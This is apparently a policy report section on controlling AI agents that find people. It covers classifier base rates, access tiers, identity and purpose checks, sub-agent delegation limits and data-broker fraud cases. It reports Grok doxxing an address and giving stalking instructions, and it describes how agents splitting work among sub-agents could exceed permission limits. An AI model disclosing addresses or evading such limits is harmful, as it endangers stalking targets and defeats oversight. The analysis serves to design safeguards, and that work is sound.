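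Other reports from the same weeks support this. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, describes the chatbot apparently posting the address of the founder of Barstool Sports publicly on X. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, found that it would also explain how to stalk people and link to hotels where a user might "surprise" a celebrity. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classes the address disclosures as an incident, meaning that harm has already occurred, rather than a hazard. The current policy's ban on doxing took effect in August 2026, after all of these reports, so they can't show how Grok behaves now.

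The other chatbots' refusals offered limited protection. In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused, but this was an easy test because the question named nobody, so there was no address to find. When Sherman asked where else to look, ChatGPT described the kinds of places that hold addresses, including people-search services, and it named ten of those services when asked for the top ten.

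ChatGPT also asked Sherman why the address was needed, so that it could judge whether the reason was appropriate and legal. That amounts to a purpose check in which the user supplies all the evidence. A dishonest user could invent in a few seconds the same court case that an honest user might mention.

### A million requests

A classifier that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests about people, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 900 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

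| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged requests are harmful, or 1.8%. The general formula is:

share of flagged requests that are harmful = pC / (pC + (1 − p)W)

Here p is the share of all requests that are harmful, C is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and W is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The result is low because harmless requests are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the harmful requests together. An agent's precision drops for the same reason when few accounts have a match. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the share of flags that are correct would rise to only about 15%.

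If the provider refuses everything the classifier flags, it turns away about 55 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That might be acceptable for home addresses, because giving one address to a stalker can lead to a death, and most people can find another way to send a letter. It seems like far too many refusals when people only want to confirm that a date's name and photo match. Human reviewers would need about 1,700 hours at two minutes a request, and they would mostly be reading the same words as the classifier.

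A much better classifier would help. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful at the same 90% catch rate, it could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless requests, instead of 5%. Models reach such low rates on easier material. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that clearly broke the rules and refused only 0.06% of benign ones. At those rates, about 62% of the flagged requests in the example would be harmful.

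Those tests cover requests whose wording shows whether they are harmful, but many people-finding requests are worded the same way whether they are harmful or not. If a stalker and a process server type the same sentence, a classifier that reads only that sentence has to flag both or neither. Among requests like these, stalkers are as common in the flagged group as in the unflagged one, 1 in 1,000 in the example. The classifier can do better only when something else differs, such as the user's earlier messages or an angry remark about the target. Even the 90% and 5% in the example may therefore be optimistic.

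Credentials are attractive because the provider can ask the users behind the 50,850 flagged requests to prove who they are instead of refusing them. A fraud victim who has lost several thousand pounds will probably accept a passport scan, and the people behind the other 949,150 requests don't have to identify themselves. A harmless user who is flagged by mistake loses some time and privacy but can still get an answer.

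But the credential now has to separate the 900 harmful requests from the 49,950 harmless ones, which the classifier could not do, and stalkers can pass identity checks too. Suppose each flagged request comes from a different user, and 90% of users pass the check whether or not they mean harm. The provider then answers 810 of the 900 harmful requests, plus the 100 that the classifier missed, or 910 out of 1,000. Refusing every flagged request would have let through only the 100, assuming that nobody reworded their request and tried again.

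An identity check can still deter people. If half of the harmful users gave up because they didn't want their real name linked to the search, and 90% of the others passed, the total would fall from 910 to 505. To get closer to the 100 that would result from refusing flagged users, the provider would have to learn something about them that a passport doesn't show, or give them less than they asked for.

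## Proposed access tiers for people-finding

With access tiers, a provider can ask for a user's profession, employer or case number as well as a passport, and can give one user a street address and another only a city. So far, the main proposals about people-finding don't include tiers, and the main proposals for tiers address other risks. The closest existing example is Microsoft's policy for its face recognition service.

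### Ideas from other fields

Lermen and colleagues consider AI "people search" on a massive scale harmful in itself, because it undermines many assumptions about privacy. They want limits on scraping, and they want AI companies to monitor their models for attempts to unmask people. Hussain calls for regular outside audits, enforceable red lines for government and private customers, and risk assessments that companies would have to publish. These proposals don't establish which users should get more access than others.

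*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into tiers, then limits who can use each tier. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the system's tier. Anyone could use a system in the lowest tier anonymously, and only vetted organisations could use one in the highest.

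Such a scheme could miss people-finding. MAIAM's list of high-consequence fields includes aviation, biological design and financial markets, but nothing resembling stalking. The capability rating might miss it too, because an agent can identify people well without a closed frontier model. And the declared use is the developer's purpose in offering the system, while the danger in people-finding depends on why a user wants to find a particular person.

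Differential access comes from cybersecurity. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it as shaping who can use models with cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Lawfare dates the term to 2025. A developer that follows this strategy promotes low-risk capabilities to everyone, gives riskier ones to users it has checked, and denies the riskiest to all but a few. Applicants whose work protects many others come first, so a company that makes software for hospitals would rank above a small shop.

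Differential access carries over to people-finding only in part. In cybersecurity, defenders use early access to fix flaws before attackers find them. Similarly, someone who learns that a data broker lists their new address can ask for its removal before a stalker looks it up, which is a good reason to let as many people as possible search for their own information. But process servers and most reporters aren't defending anyone in this sense, so differential access gives no obvious way to rank them.

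Two other proposals concern AI agents in general. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to see what agents are doing: identifiers attached to their actions, monitoring while they work, and activity logs for later investigation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that show a website which person an agent works for and what that person has allowed it to do. Its examples include booking flights and processing insurance claims.

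### Microsoft's gate on face recognition

Microsoft sells face recognition to software developers through its Face API, part of the Azure cloud service. On 21 June 2022 it introduced a Limited Access policy that, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022), required customers to register and get approval for functions that reveal or confirm who someone is. Existing customers had a year to comply before they lost access.

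| Function | What it does | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds faces in a picture | No |
| Attributes | Reports features such as head pose | No |
| Redaction | Blurs or blocks faces | No |
| Verification | Checks whether two images show the same person | Yes |
| Identification | Looks for a face among those the customer has enrolled | Yes |
| Celebrity recognition | Names famous people | Yes |

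Only approved partners and "managed customers", meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, are eligible for access. They choose a use case when they register. Microsoft decides at its sole discretion whether to approve them, and may later ask them to confirm their details again. Microsoft states that it isn't accepting requests to become a managed customer. It applies the same conditions to celebrity recognition and to face identification in its video-indexing service.

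Under Microsoft's list of approved uses, companies may check a customer's identity, let enrolled staff through a door, personalise a shared screen for people who have consented, catch duplicate and banned users, or search media and entertainment archives for a face. Public bodies get several of the same uses and some that are closer to people-finding. They may identify missing people, crime victims and the dead, carry out search and rescue, and respond to an emergency in which someone faces death or serious injury.

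Microsoft gives police much less access to its face recognition service. Law enforcement and court officials may use identification to help prosecute or defend a suspect who is already in custody, if the law specifically authorises it, the country has an independent judiciary and the person isn't a minor. Police departments in the United States can't use the service. Microsoft announced that ban in June 2020 and said it would last until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. Worldwide, officers on patrol may not use live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in public.

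Approved customers must also give notice, obtain consent and delete biometric data as data protection law requires. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* adds that they must build in meaningful human oversight and strong technical limits on inputs and outputs. Microsoft also advises customers to avoid the persistent tracking of individuals, but it words the police rules as prohibitions.

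None of the approved commercial uses covers looking up a stranger. The identification function searches only the faces a customer has enrolled, so an office door system can recognise the staff but not a passer-by. Google's image service similarly limits celebrity recognition to a fixed list. A people-finding agent, however, searches the open web, and no provider could list in advance everyone a customer might look for.

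Microsoft's policy shows that a large company can keep such a capability restricted by customer and purpose for years. It is weaker evidence that restrictions stop stalkers, because few stalkers were likely to be business customers with an account manager, and a public face search engine suits them better.

### What a tier can limit

A provider could follow Microsoft's example and restrict some kinds of information while leaving others open. The provider's agent might give anyone a company's phone number, a politician's office address or the name of a scientific paper's author, but ask for a credential before naming the person in a photo or giving a private individual's home address. Faces probably need the strictest controls, because a face is harder to change than a username or an address.

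Confirming a match also reveals less than finding one. Someone vetting a date could submit a photo from the dating profile and one from the LinkedIn page the date sent, and learn only whether the faces match. But a user could also compare a stranger's photo with 500 staff portraits, one by one, until one matched, so the provider would have to limit the number of comparisons. It would also have to explain the results, since Microsoft warns that a confidence score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two faces match.

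Chan and colleagues recommend that anyone who gets access to records about agents should see the least detail and the fewest records that serve their purpose. The same rule would suit people searches, since their results can be more or less precise. A fraud victim may need only the seller's legal name and country to file a complaint, while a process server needs a street address.

Disclosing someone's city is usually safer than disclosing their street, but how much safer depends on the person. Learning that a John Smith lives in London helps a stalker very little. If the target has a rare surname and has moved to a small town, the town's name may be enough to find their address on a people-search site. For some purposes, the provider can avoid giving any location by forwarding the requester's message to the person.

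A daily limit on targets would mainly slow bulk searches. At five targets a day, one account would need almost 49 years to work through the 89,000 Hacker News users in Lermen and colleagues' test. Someone with 1,000 accounts could do it in 18 days, so the limit works only if identity checks stop people from opening many accounts.

Bulk attackers also gain accuracy from having many targets. Lermen and colleagues had a model compare proposed matches in pairs and rank them by plausibility. This raised recall significantly, but it only works with a large set of people. The limit would not affect a stalker, who has one target.

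Requiring consent would work in some cases, such as when two people agree to verify each other before a date. Debtors and fraudsters, however, will seldom agree to let anyone find them. The provider could instead notify people that someone has searched for them, if it has a safe way to reach them. That notice could give an abuse survivor an early warning, but it would also give a fraudster under investigation by a reporter a chance to delete the evidence. Delaying the notice by 90 days would protect the reporter's work but could make the warning useless to the survivor.

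The provider would also have to decide whether to name the searcher in the notice. A survivor who checks whether her former husband has moved nearby wouldn't want him to receive a message with her name in it.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent looking for the author of the forum posts might start several sub-agents, one to read court records and another to compare usernames. If every sub-agent inherits the user's full permissions, the user can exceed the tier's limits. For example, if a tier allows five targets a day and an agent starts 20 sub-agents, each with its own allowance of five, together they can look up 100 people a day.

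South and colleagues build their credentials from three tokens, which are signed digital records. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, links the two and can specify what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A website that trusts the issuer can check all three before it lets the agent in.

The user signs the delegation token, which makes sense when the aim is to protect the user from an agent that overspends or opens the wrong files. In people-finding, however, a stalker could sign a token that authorizes searches for anyone's address. The provider would therefore have to set the outer limit on the agent's access, and the user could only narrow it.

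A written instruction is too weak to enforce that limit. South and colleagues argue that natural language is too ambiguous to serve as the only control on an agent's permissions. They prefer to start from machine-readable lists of the resources an agent may use. Such a list could let a process server's agent open court and property records but not social media.

The list wouldn't stop the agent from looking up the defendant's sister in the same property records. To prevent that, the token would have to name the target. That works when the user wants to locate a known person, but not when the user is trying to learn the person's name.

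Sub-agents need their own identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that OAuth tokens, which many websites use to grant access, can't link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. An agent identifier could make that link and expose an agent that splits a harmful task among several sub-agents. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes attaching identifiers to single instances, such as one chat session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends instance-level identifiers, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical sub-agents apart.

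*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers ways to stop permissions from growing as agents pass them on. Some credentials cryptographically prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it received. Another system, Bounded Agents, tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A shared budget would limit all 20 sub-agents to five targets in total. With a rule on combinations, the provider could refuse to give a home address in any session that began by unmasking a pseudonymous account. VERA can revoke one route to a shared agent while others stay open, so a newsroom could keep its search agent after one reporter lost access.

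All of this works only on agents that carry the credentials. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A user can also copy half-finished results into another company's agent, which would have no record of the first session.

### A three-tier example

The scheme below is invented to show how these choices fit together.

| | Self-search | Verified professionals | Approved organisations |
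|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Anyone who passes an ID check and a live face check | Process servers, lawyers, licensed investigators, reporters | Missing-persons charities, bank fraud teams, police forces |
| Whom they may search for | Themselves | One person for each stated purpose | People covered by a use agreed in advance |
| Most precise answer | Which sites list their address | A name for reporters, a street address for court papers | A street address, if the agreed use requires it |
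| Targets a day | One | Five | Set by contract |
| Notice to the person | Not needed | After 90 days | When the case closes |
| Sub-agents | May search only for the user | Share the user's five targets | Share one limit and carry the ID of a named employee |

A stalker who wants a former partner's new address might pose as her in the self-search tier, which is the easiest to enter, perhaps using an old scan of her passport and photos from the relationship. The tier therefore needs a live face check. A stalker who could fake that check, or force her to take it, would learn which websites to visit to find the address, which is almost as good as having it. A more cautious service would send removal requests to those sites itself and tell the user only how many had succeeded.

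The second tier excludes most stalkers because they don't work in a suitable profession. A stalker who is a process server would meet that requirement and would then need only a believable court case. A stalker with money could hire a licensed investigator and invent a debt as the reason for the search.

The abuse survivor does not need an employer or profession to check her own exposure. She learns that two people-search sites list her new address and asks them to remove it. To run the check, she has to trust the service with her passport, her face and probably her address, since the agent must recognise it when it appears. If her abuser can read her email, he can look in her account with the service too.

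She also can't use self-search to find out whether he has moved to her town. She would need a lawyer in the second tier for that, or a victim-support organisation that had joined the third.

The freelance reporter wants to know who runs an account that spreads forged documents. A staff reporter could show a letter from an employer. The freelancer might have a press card, some published articles or a commission from an editor, and the provider would have to decide whether that is enough. If it is, she gets a name and a way to ask for comment, but not a home address, which she rarely needs.

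The log may worry her more than the missing address, because it lets a technology company see whom she is investigating. If her investigation leads to that company or one of its large customers, she would do better to use another tool.

The police officer, whose force has already joined the third tier, enters the case number of a missing man and gets a street address. The force's contract covers missing people, so the service refuses when the officer asks who runs an account that announced a protest. But the officer could enter the missing man's case number and search for an ex-wife. Unless the token for that case names the man, the tier wouldn't prevent this search, and only a later review of the log could reveal it.

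### Who gets left out

Of these four users, the police officer gets the most access for the least effort, and the freelance reporter may get none. The main objection to access tiers is that they favour people with institutions behind them, and could limit an ability that anyone can now buy for a few dollars mostly to police forces and large companies.

Microsoft's policy supports the first half of the objection, because a freelancer without an account team isn't eligible for face recognition, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Access to restricted cybersecurity models has been similarly uneven between countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how Britain gained access to Anthropic's Mythos and the European Union was offered it, while most other governments had neither. Lawfare adds that access alone isn't enough. It found that neither Anthropic's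 small group of users nor OpenAI's broader programme came with a concrete plan to help the organisations most in need of better defences.

A tiered people-finding service would also give power to whoever runs it, because it would create a central record of who is looking for whom. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) identifies the centralisation of surveillance data, with links to other databases, as a feature that enables authoritarian practices in several of the AI systems it examines, including China's IJOP. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse information about agents to watch the agents' users. They also warn that if useful services accept only agents from certified companies, people will feel strong pressure to use those companies, however invasive their logging.

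One reply is that tiers can restrict powerful users as well as weak ones. Microsoft bars American police from a service that it sells to theatres and banks that meet its conditions, and a people-finding provider could do the same or demand a court order for every police search. Tiers do make this possible, but a company that adopts a ban at its own discretion can also drop it. Large customers can also negotiate their terms, while ordinary users get the standard ones. Hussain cites OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War, whose red lines are supposed to rule out mass domestic surveillance.

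Another reply is to let outside organizations decide who qualifies. A journalists' union could vouch for freelancers and a victim-support charity for survivors, so that nobody would need an employer or an account manager. This seems the most practical way to help the freelance reporter. But it would give the union the power to decide who counts as a journalist, and in countries where the state issues press cards, the government would have that power.

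Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and some newer proposals would have them do so. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rejects leaving the tiers to developers alone and recommends independent certification. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider the companies' cybersecurity programmes too limited in scope and want a federal one. A federal programme makes more sense for defending power stations than for finding people. In people-finding, it would reduce the companies' discretion but give control to a government whose police are among the users critics worry about most.

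Chan and colleagues suggest ways to make the system less centralized. Free, open-source identifiers would let people run their own agents and still meet the requirements, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. Users or their representatives could control the logs through a data trust. Services could also ask for identifiers only where the risk is high. In people-finding, they would ask for credentials for requests such as finding a home address or identifying an unknown face, but not for most requests about people.

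Shevlane also replied that open access doesn't spread power evenly. Refusing all people-finding requests would also leave power uneven, since police forces and banks would still have their own databases.

The objection is much weaker if the services open to people without a professional credential are good. Private individuals could search for themselves, get a yes-or-no check of a date's photo, or have a message forwarded to someone, which would cover much of what they legitimately want. These services wouldn't help a tenant who wants to know which landlord is using an anonymous account to threaten people in the building. The tenant has no press card and no case number yet, and a forwarded message would only warn the landlord.

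## Checking who the user is and why they are searching

Access tiers only help if the provider can tell a process server from a stalker posing as one. The provider has to check who the user is and, separately, why they want to find someone. American data brokers have run both checks on paying customers for decades. This is the longest test of such checks for people-finding, and most of the publicly known results are bad.

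### What each step of an identity check proves

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from a US government agency, sets out how a service can establish that an applicant is a particular real person. Suppose the process server applies for the professional tier. The service asks for a document such as a driving licence, looks for signs of forgery, and compares the details with the issuing office's records or another reliable source. If the licence passes these checks, it is genuine and the person named on it exists, but the applicant could have stolen it.

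A live face match guards against the use of a stolen licence. Software or an employee compares the applicant's face with the photo on the licence. NIST also accepts some other proofs, such as logging in to an existing bank account. It does not accept security questions, which a former partner could often answer.

An impostor can also fake a face. iProov (2025), which sells face checks, notes that the standard now requires many remote services to look for masks, replayed videos and deepfakes. At NIST's strictest level, a trained employee meets the applicant in person. That might suit a tier that gives out home addresses, but it would be expensive and exclude people who live far from an office.

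The provider then has to check the user's profession or employer. It can look up a licence number in a public register, or call the employer on a number it found itself. A match shows that someone of that name holds the licence or has the job, but not that the employer knows about the search.

These checks happen when the account opens, and someone else may be using it a month later. A second login factor, such as the hardware-backed passkeys that OpenAI requires for trusted cyber access, shows that whoever logs in has the device linked to the account, but the owner can still lend that device to a friend.

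Credentials also go out of date when reporters change jobs or investigators lose their licences. NIST requires services to document what would trigger a new check, such as a user recovering a lost account. If the provider repeats the check only once a year, an investigator who loses their licence could keep access for months.

A stalker can pass all of these steps with his own passport, face and phone. NIST treats a person's suitability for a service as outside the scope of its guidelines.

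### Evidence of purpose

To learn why someone is searching, the provider can ask for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who backs it up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The user | The user lies |
| Case reference | A court or police force | The case is real, but the target has nothing to do with it |
| Consent | The person sought | The user forges it or forces the person to sign |
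| Court order | A judge | The user forges it or misleads the judge |

A signed statement is weak evidence, but it can make a lie punishable. A case reference is better if the provider looks up the case and confirms that the target is a party to it. Even then, a determined stalker could get a valid reference by suing the target, since almost anyone can start a civil case.

A court order is the only one of the four that requires an independent person to consider whether the search should happen. Getting one is slow, and a fraud victim who has lost a few hundred pounds is unlikely to go to court for it.

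### Permissible purposes in American law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, governs companies that sell reports on people's credit and background. The U.S. Code section *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* lists the acceptable reasons for providing a report, including decisions about credit, jobs and insurance, child support, and transactions that the person started. A company can also provide a report if a court orders it or the person gives written instructions to do so.

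The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires customers to identify themselves, certify their purposes and promise not to use the report for anything else. The company must make "a reasonable effort" to verify a new customer's identity and stated uses before selling them a report. It must refuse if it has good grounds to think the purpose isn't on the law's list of permitted purposes.

The Act allows a general certification, so a lender can certify its purpose once and then order thousands of reports, rather than certifying a purpose for each search. The person searched for can ask the company who obtained their report in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for a job. The company doesn't have to alert them to a search, so this right helps someone who already suspects one.

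The Act also does little to protect addresses. Many brokers sell what they call non-FCRA data, which customers may not use to decide on credit, insurance or employment but can use to find people. The Act also lets credit reporting companies give a government agency a person's name, addresses and employers even if the agency has none of the listed purposes.

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 is closer to people-finding, because it covers the personal information in state driver and vehicle records. As set out in the U.S. Code, it allows disclosure for serving court papers, for investigation "in anticipation of litigation", and to anyone with the person's written consent. Licensed private investigators may get the data for any purpose the act permits, but the act has no separate category for reporters.

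Investigation before a lawsuit is a broad category, since someone with a grudge can easily say they plan to sue. To back up its list, the law also makes it illegal to lie to obtain the records, and requires most recipients who resell the data to record who received it and why, and to keep that record for five years.

For requests that fit none of its categories, the Act also lets a state mail a copy of the request to the person concerned and release the information only if they agree. A people-finding service could do something similar by forwarding messages, so that the requester learns nothing unless the person wants to be found.

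### ChoicePoint's impostors

ChoicePoint, a data broker with more than 50,000 business customers, told the public that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process." In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of selling credit histories to impostors.

According to the agency, ChoicePoint approved applicants who lied about their credentials and listed commercial mail drops as their business addresses. Some reportedly used fax machines in shops to apply on behalf of several supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint did not tighten its checks even after subpoenas alerted it to fraud going back to 2001.

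The ChoicePoint breach exposed the records of more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 cases of identity theft. The company settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million in redress. The court order also required it to visit some customers' premises and audit how they used the reports. A visit would show whether a business address was only a mail drop, but it would reveal little about a freelance reporter who works from home.

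The order didn't prevent another breach. In 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and didn't notice for four months. The FTC found that during that time an unknown person ran unauthorised searches for 30 days and put 13,750 people at risk. ChoicePoint paid another $275,000.

### A stalker who gave his name

Unlike ChoicePoint's impostors, Liam Youens, who stalked a New Hampshire woman named Amy Boyer, apparently did not have to lie about who he was. In July 1999 he went to Docusearch, an online investigation service whose president was a licensed private investigator in Florida. The New Hampshire Supreme Court describes what happened in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (Dalianis, 2003).

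Youens gave Docusearch his name, address and phone number and paid by credit card. He bought Boyer's Social Security number for $45, her home address for $30 and her workplace for $109. He also paid $20 for a search for her date of birth, which found only other people named Amy Boyer. He spent $204 in total, not counting an order that Docusearch refunded.

Youens had given Docusearch a home address for Boyer at the start, so the most useful information he bought may have been her work address. A subcontractor got it by phoning Boyer and lying about who was calling and why. The subcontractor didn't know why Youens wanted it. On 15 October Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself.

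Youens would probably have passed a modern identity check. Having to explain his search might have led him to invent a reason, and having to prove that reason might have stopped him. The threat of prosecution would probably have done little to deter him, because he was prepared to die.

Youens also kept a website that referred to stalking and killing Boyer. An AI agent that searched for the customer as well as the target might have found it. But a provider that did this routinely would have to investigate all its customers to catch a few dangerous ones.

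The court ruled that investigators and information brokers must take reasonable care before they sell someone's personal information, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. It added that this is especially true when the seller doesn't know the client or the client's purpose. The ruling is about New Hampshire law and human investigators, but its reasoning seems to fit an AI service that gives out addresses without checking who is asking or why.

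The court held that a work address is not private if the public can readily see the person there. Boyer's family therefore could not sue over the phone call as an intrusion on her seclusion, but they could sue over the deception under the state's consumer protection law.

### A real employer and a false purpose

In August 2018, Marquis Hooper, a Navy IT manager, opened an account with a company that sells personal data only to businesses and agencies with a lawful need for it. He did work for the Navy, but he falsely told the company that the Navy needed him to run background checks. *Former Navy IT Manager Sentenced to over 5 Years in Prison* (2023), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, describes the case.

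Hooper added his wife to the account, and together they stole more than 9,000 people's data and sold it for $160,000 in bitcoin. At least one buyer used a victim's data to make a fake driving licence and tried to withdraw money from the victim's bank account. The company closed Hooper's account in December 2018 for suspected fraud.

Hooper then offered an accomplice $2,500 for every month a replacement account stayed open. The accomplice told the same story, but this time the company wanted a signature from a Navy supply officer, who has the authority to buy such services. The conspirators sent a forged contract, a fake licence and a forged letter from a commanding officer. The company refused to open the account.

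The new requirement was better because it involved someone other than the person who wanted the data. A people-finding service could similarly ask a newspaper's legal department to confirm a reporter's need for the data, or a police force's data officer to confirm an officer's. It would have to contact them directly, because users could forge any letter they supplied themselves.

### Stolen and rented accounts

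Criminals can also skip the check by using the account of someone who has already passed it. In 2023 a service on a messaging app sold background reports on almost any American for $8 to $40. Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, asked the data broker USinfoSearch where the data came from. The company first suggested that thieves had taken it from somewhere else, but later acknowledged that thieves had got into the account of one of its vetted clients.

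The seller claimed to run about 500 lookups a day. If all of them went through one account, a limit of five targets a day would have cut the number of lookups by 99%. But the same limit would also have made the account useless to a bank or a large debt collector, which may have thousands of legitimate searches to run.

USinfoSearch also said that several fraudsters a month applied, posing as business owners or executives, with licences that looked exactly like the originals. The company's general manager said he caught them with checks that didn't rely on the documents alone. Some tried again within a week with the same credentials, and the police were reluctant to act.

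An earlier impostor, the Vietnamese hacker Hieu Minh Ngo, got access through Court Ventures, which shared data with USinfoSearch. He was a customer there, posing as an American private investigator. When the credit bureau Experian bought Court Ventures in 2012, it inherited Ngo as a client. Rechecking every customer at the time of the sale might have exposed him.

Reporters from 404 Media tested a similar service. Their article, *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America*, reports that $15, a name and a state were enough to get every US address where the target had lived, along with relatives' names, phone numbers and driving licence details. Criminals had gained access to this kind of data partly by stealing the identities of former police officers.

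Underground sellers often call these services "TLO", after TLOxp, a database that the credit bureau TransUnion offers to debt collectors, police and others. 404 Media's *Feds Charge Alleged 'TLO' Underground Data Broker* reports that the authorities charged a Baltimore man with selling the personal data of more than 5,000 victims. The label doesn't prove that the data came from TLOxp. TransUnion told Vice that it checks all users rigorously, and that fraudsters often pass off other data as TLOxp's.

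Some account holders appear to sell lookups to other people. 404 Media found dozens of sellers on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, who claimed to have access to TLOxp and offered to look people up. Some advertised Social Security numbers for as little as $30. Fiverr removed the listings after the reporters asked about them. A hardware key would not have stopped this, because the customer never logs in.

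Vetted users can also leak what they find. Vice's *Someone Scraped Massive Bank of Personal Data Used by Private Investigators* describes a website, apparently connected to a real estate firm, that held thousands of TLO search results behind an easily discovered password. Anyone who found the password could read them without passing any check.

Police accounts are particularly valuable because they open databases that private customers can't use. In 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced Sagar Steven Singh to 27 months in prison and Nicholas Ceraolo to 25. According to *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, they used an officer's stolen password to enter a federal law enforcement portal. Singh sent one victim their Social Security number and home address, and threatened to harm their family unless they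 handed over their Instagram accounts.

A second login factor might have stopped them. Unusual activity can also expose a stolen account. Kodex, a company that screens police requests for data, told Krebs on Security that it had spotted a stolen Indian police email account partly because its user was connecting from Brazil. Kodex can also show one company whether the same officer has sent requests to others, which makes it harder for an impostor to start afresh with each company.

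These cases come from prosecutions and news reports, so they provide little evidence of how many criminals the checks turned away. The prices are more informative. If a criminal can buy someone's address history for $15, the brokers' credentialing has not made such data expensive, though the buyer still has to find a seller and risk a scam.

### Searching through someone else

A user can also ask someone with better access to run the search. In 2024 New York police wanted to identify a young man in video stills. Their own face recognition software found no match, and police rules limited them to arrest and parole photos unless a senior official approved a wider search.

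In *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, the judge recounts how a fire marshal ran a picture through the fire department's Clearview AI tool, which searches photos from across the web. The marshal sent a police detective matching photos from a high school graduation, and the detective replied with a name and a driving licence number. The marshal then used the fire department's access to get the man's licence photo, which the police could not have obtained without a court's permission. The alleged victim picked an altered version of that photo out of a set.

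Prosecutors said the marshal had seen a wanted notice and acted alone. The judge found that the emails did not establish who had made the first call, and even suggested that the police might have asked for help. Nobody disputed that the police needed the Clearview search and the licence photo to identify the man.

In June 2025 the judge dismissed the case because the prosecution had failed to hand over fire department records and other material, and so was not properly ready for trial in time. The judge called the search a clear breach of police policy but did not dismiss the case for that reason.

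*Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the Legal Aid Society, asked the police department's inspector general to investigate. The society, which represents defendants, argued that the department also got around its rules internally. In another case, the unit responsible for face recognition found no match, but an intelligence unit supplied one a few hours later. The police arrested Trevis Williams, who didn't fit the victim's description and turned out to be the wrong man. The society doesn't know which photos the intelligence unit searched.

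The detective and the fire marshal would both have passed an identity check, since each was a real official with a real account. A log kept by Clearview might have shown only the marshal's search. To catch searches made for someone else, a provider would have to ask each user on whose behalf they are searching and apply that person's limits as well.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone who buys a report to resell it must already, in most cases, tell the company that supplied it who the final user is and what they want it for. The same rule in people-finding would require a private investigator to name the client, and the provider could then check the client too. Lawyers and reporters would object, because they often have to keep their clients and sources secret. Users could also evade the rule by leaving out a name, as a fire marshal might when searching as a favour to a detective.

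### Identity documents as a target

Identity checks also put honest users' data at risk. In the earlier example of a million requests, the provider would ask for identity documents on 50,850 requests to identify the users behind 900 harmful ones. If each request came from a different user, it would collect passports or licences from almost 50,000 people who meant no harm.

In 2026, a criminal service was offering scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, according to *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026). The service also claimed to have over 10 million identification cards and at least 579,000 medical cards.

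The journalist Brian Krebs, whose own licence was for sale, searched for friends and relatives with their permission and found nine of them. All nine had travelled on or near the date stamped on their scans. Several had shown their licences to rent a car, and a researcher whose licence was also for sale had let a cannabis shop scan it.

The leak was traced to IDScan.net, an identity verification company in Louisiana, and the FBI opened an inquiry. IDScan.net later confirmed a breach in which hackers may have accessed customer data on its cloud platform (Markovic, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web*). By early September, the company faced four proposed class actions (Abdullahi, 2026, *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*).

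A driving licence normally shows a name, a face and a home address, so a searchable collection of licences is itself a people-finding tool. It could also help impostors pass identity checks elsewhere. Some of the stolen records included infrared and ultraviolet images of both sides of the card, which would probably help a forger.

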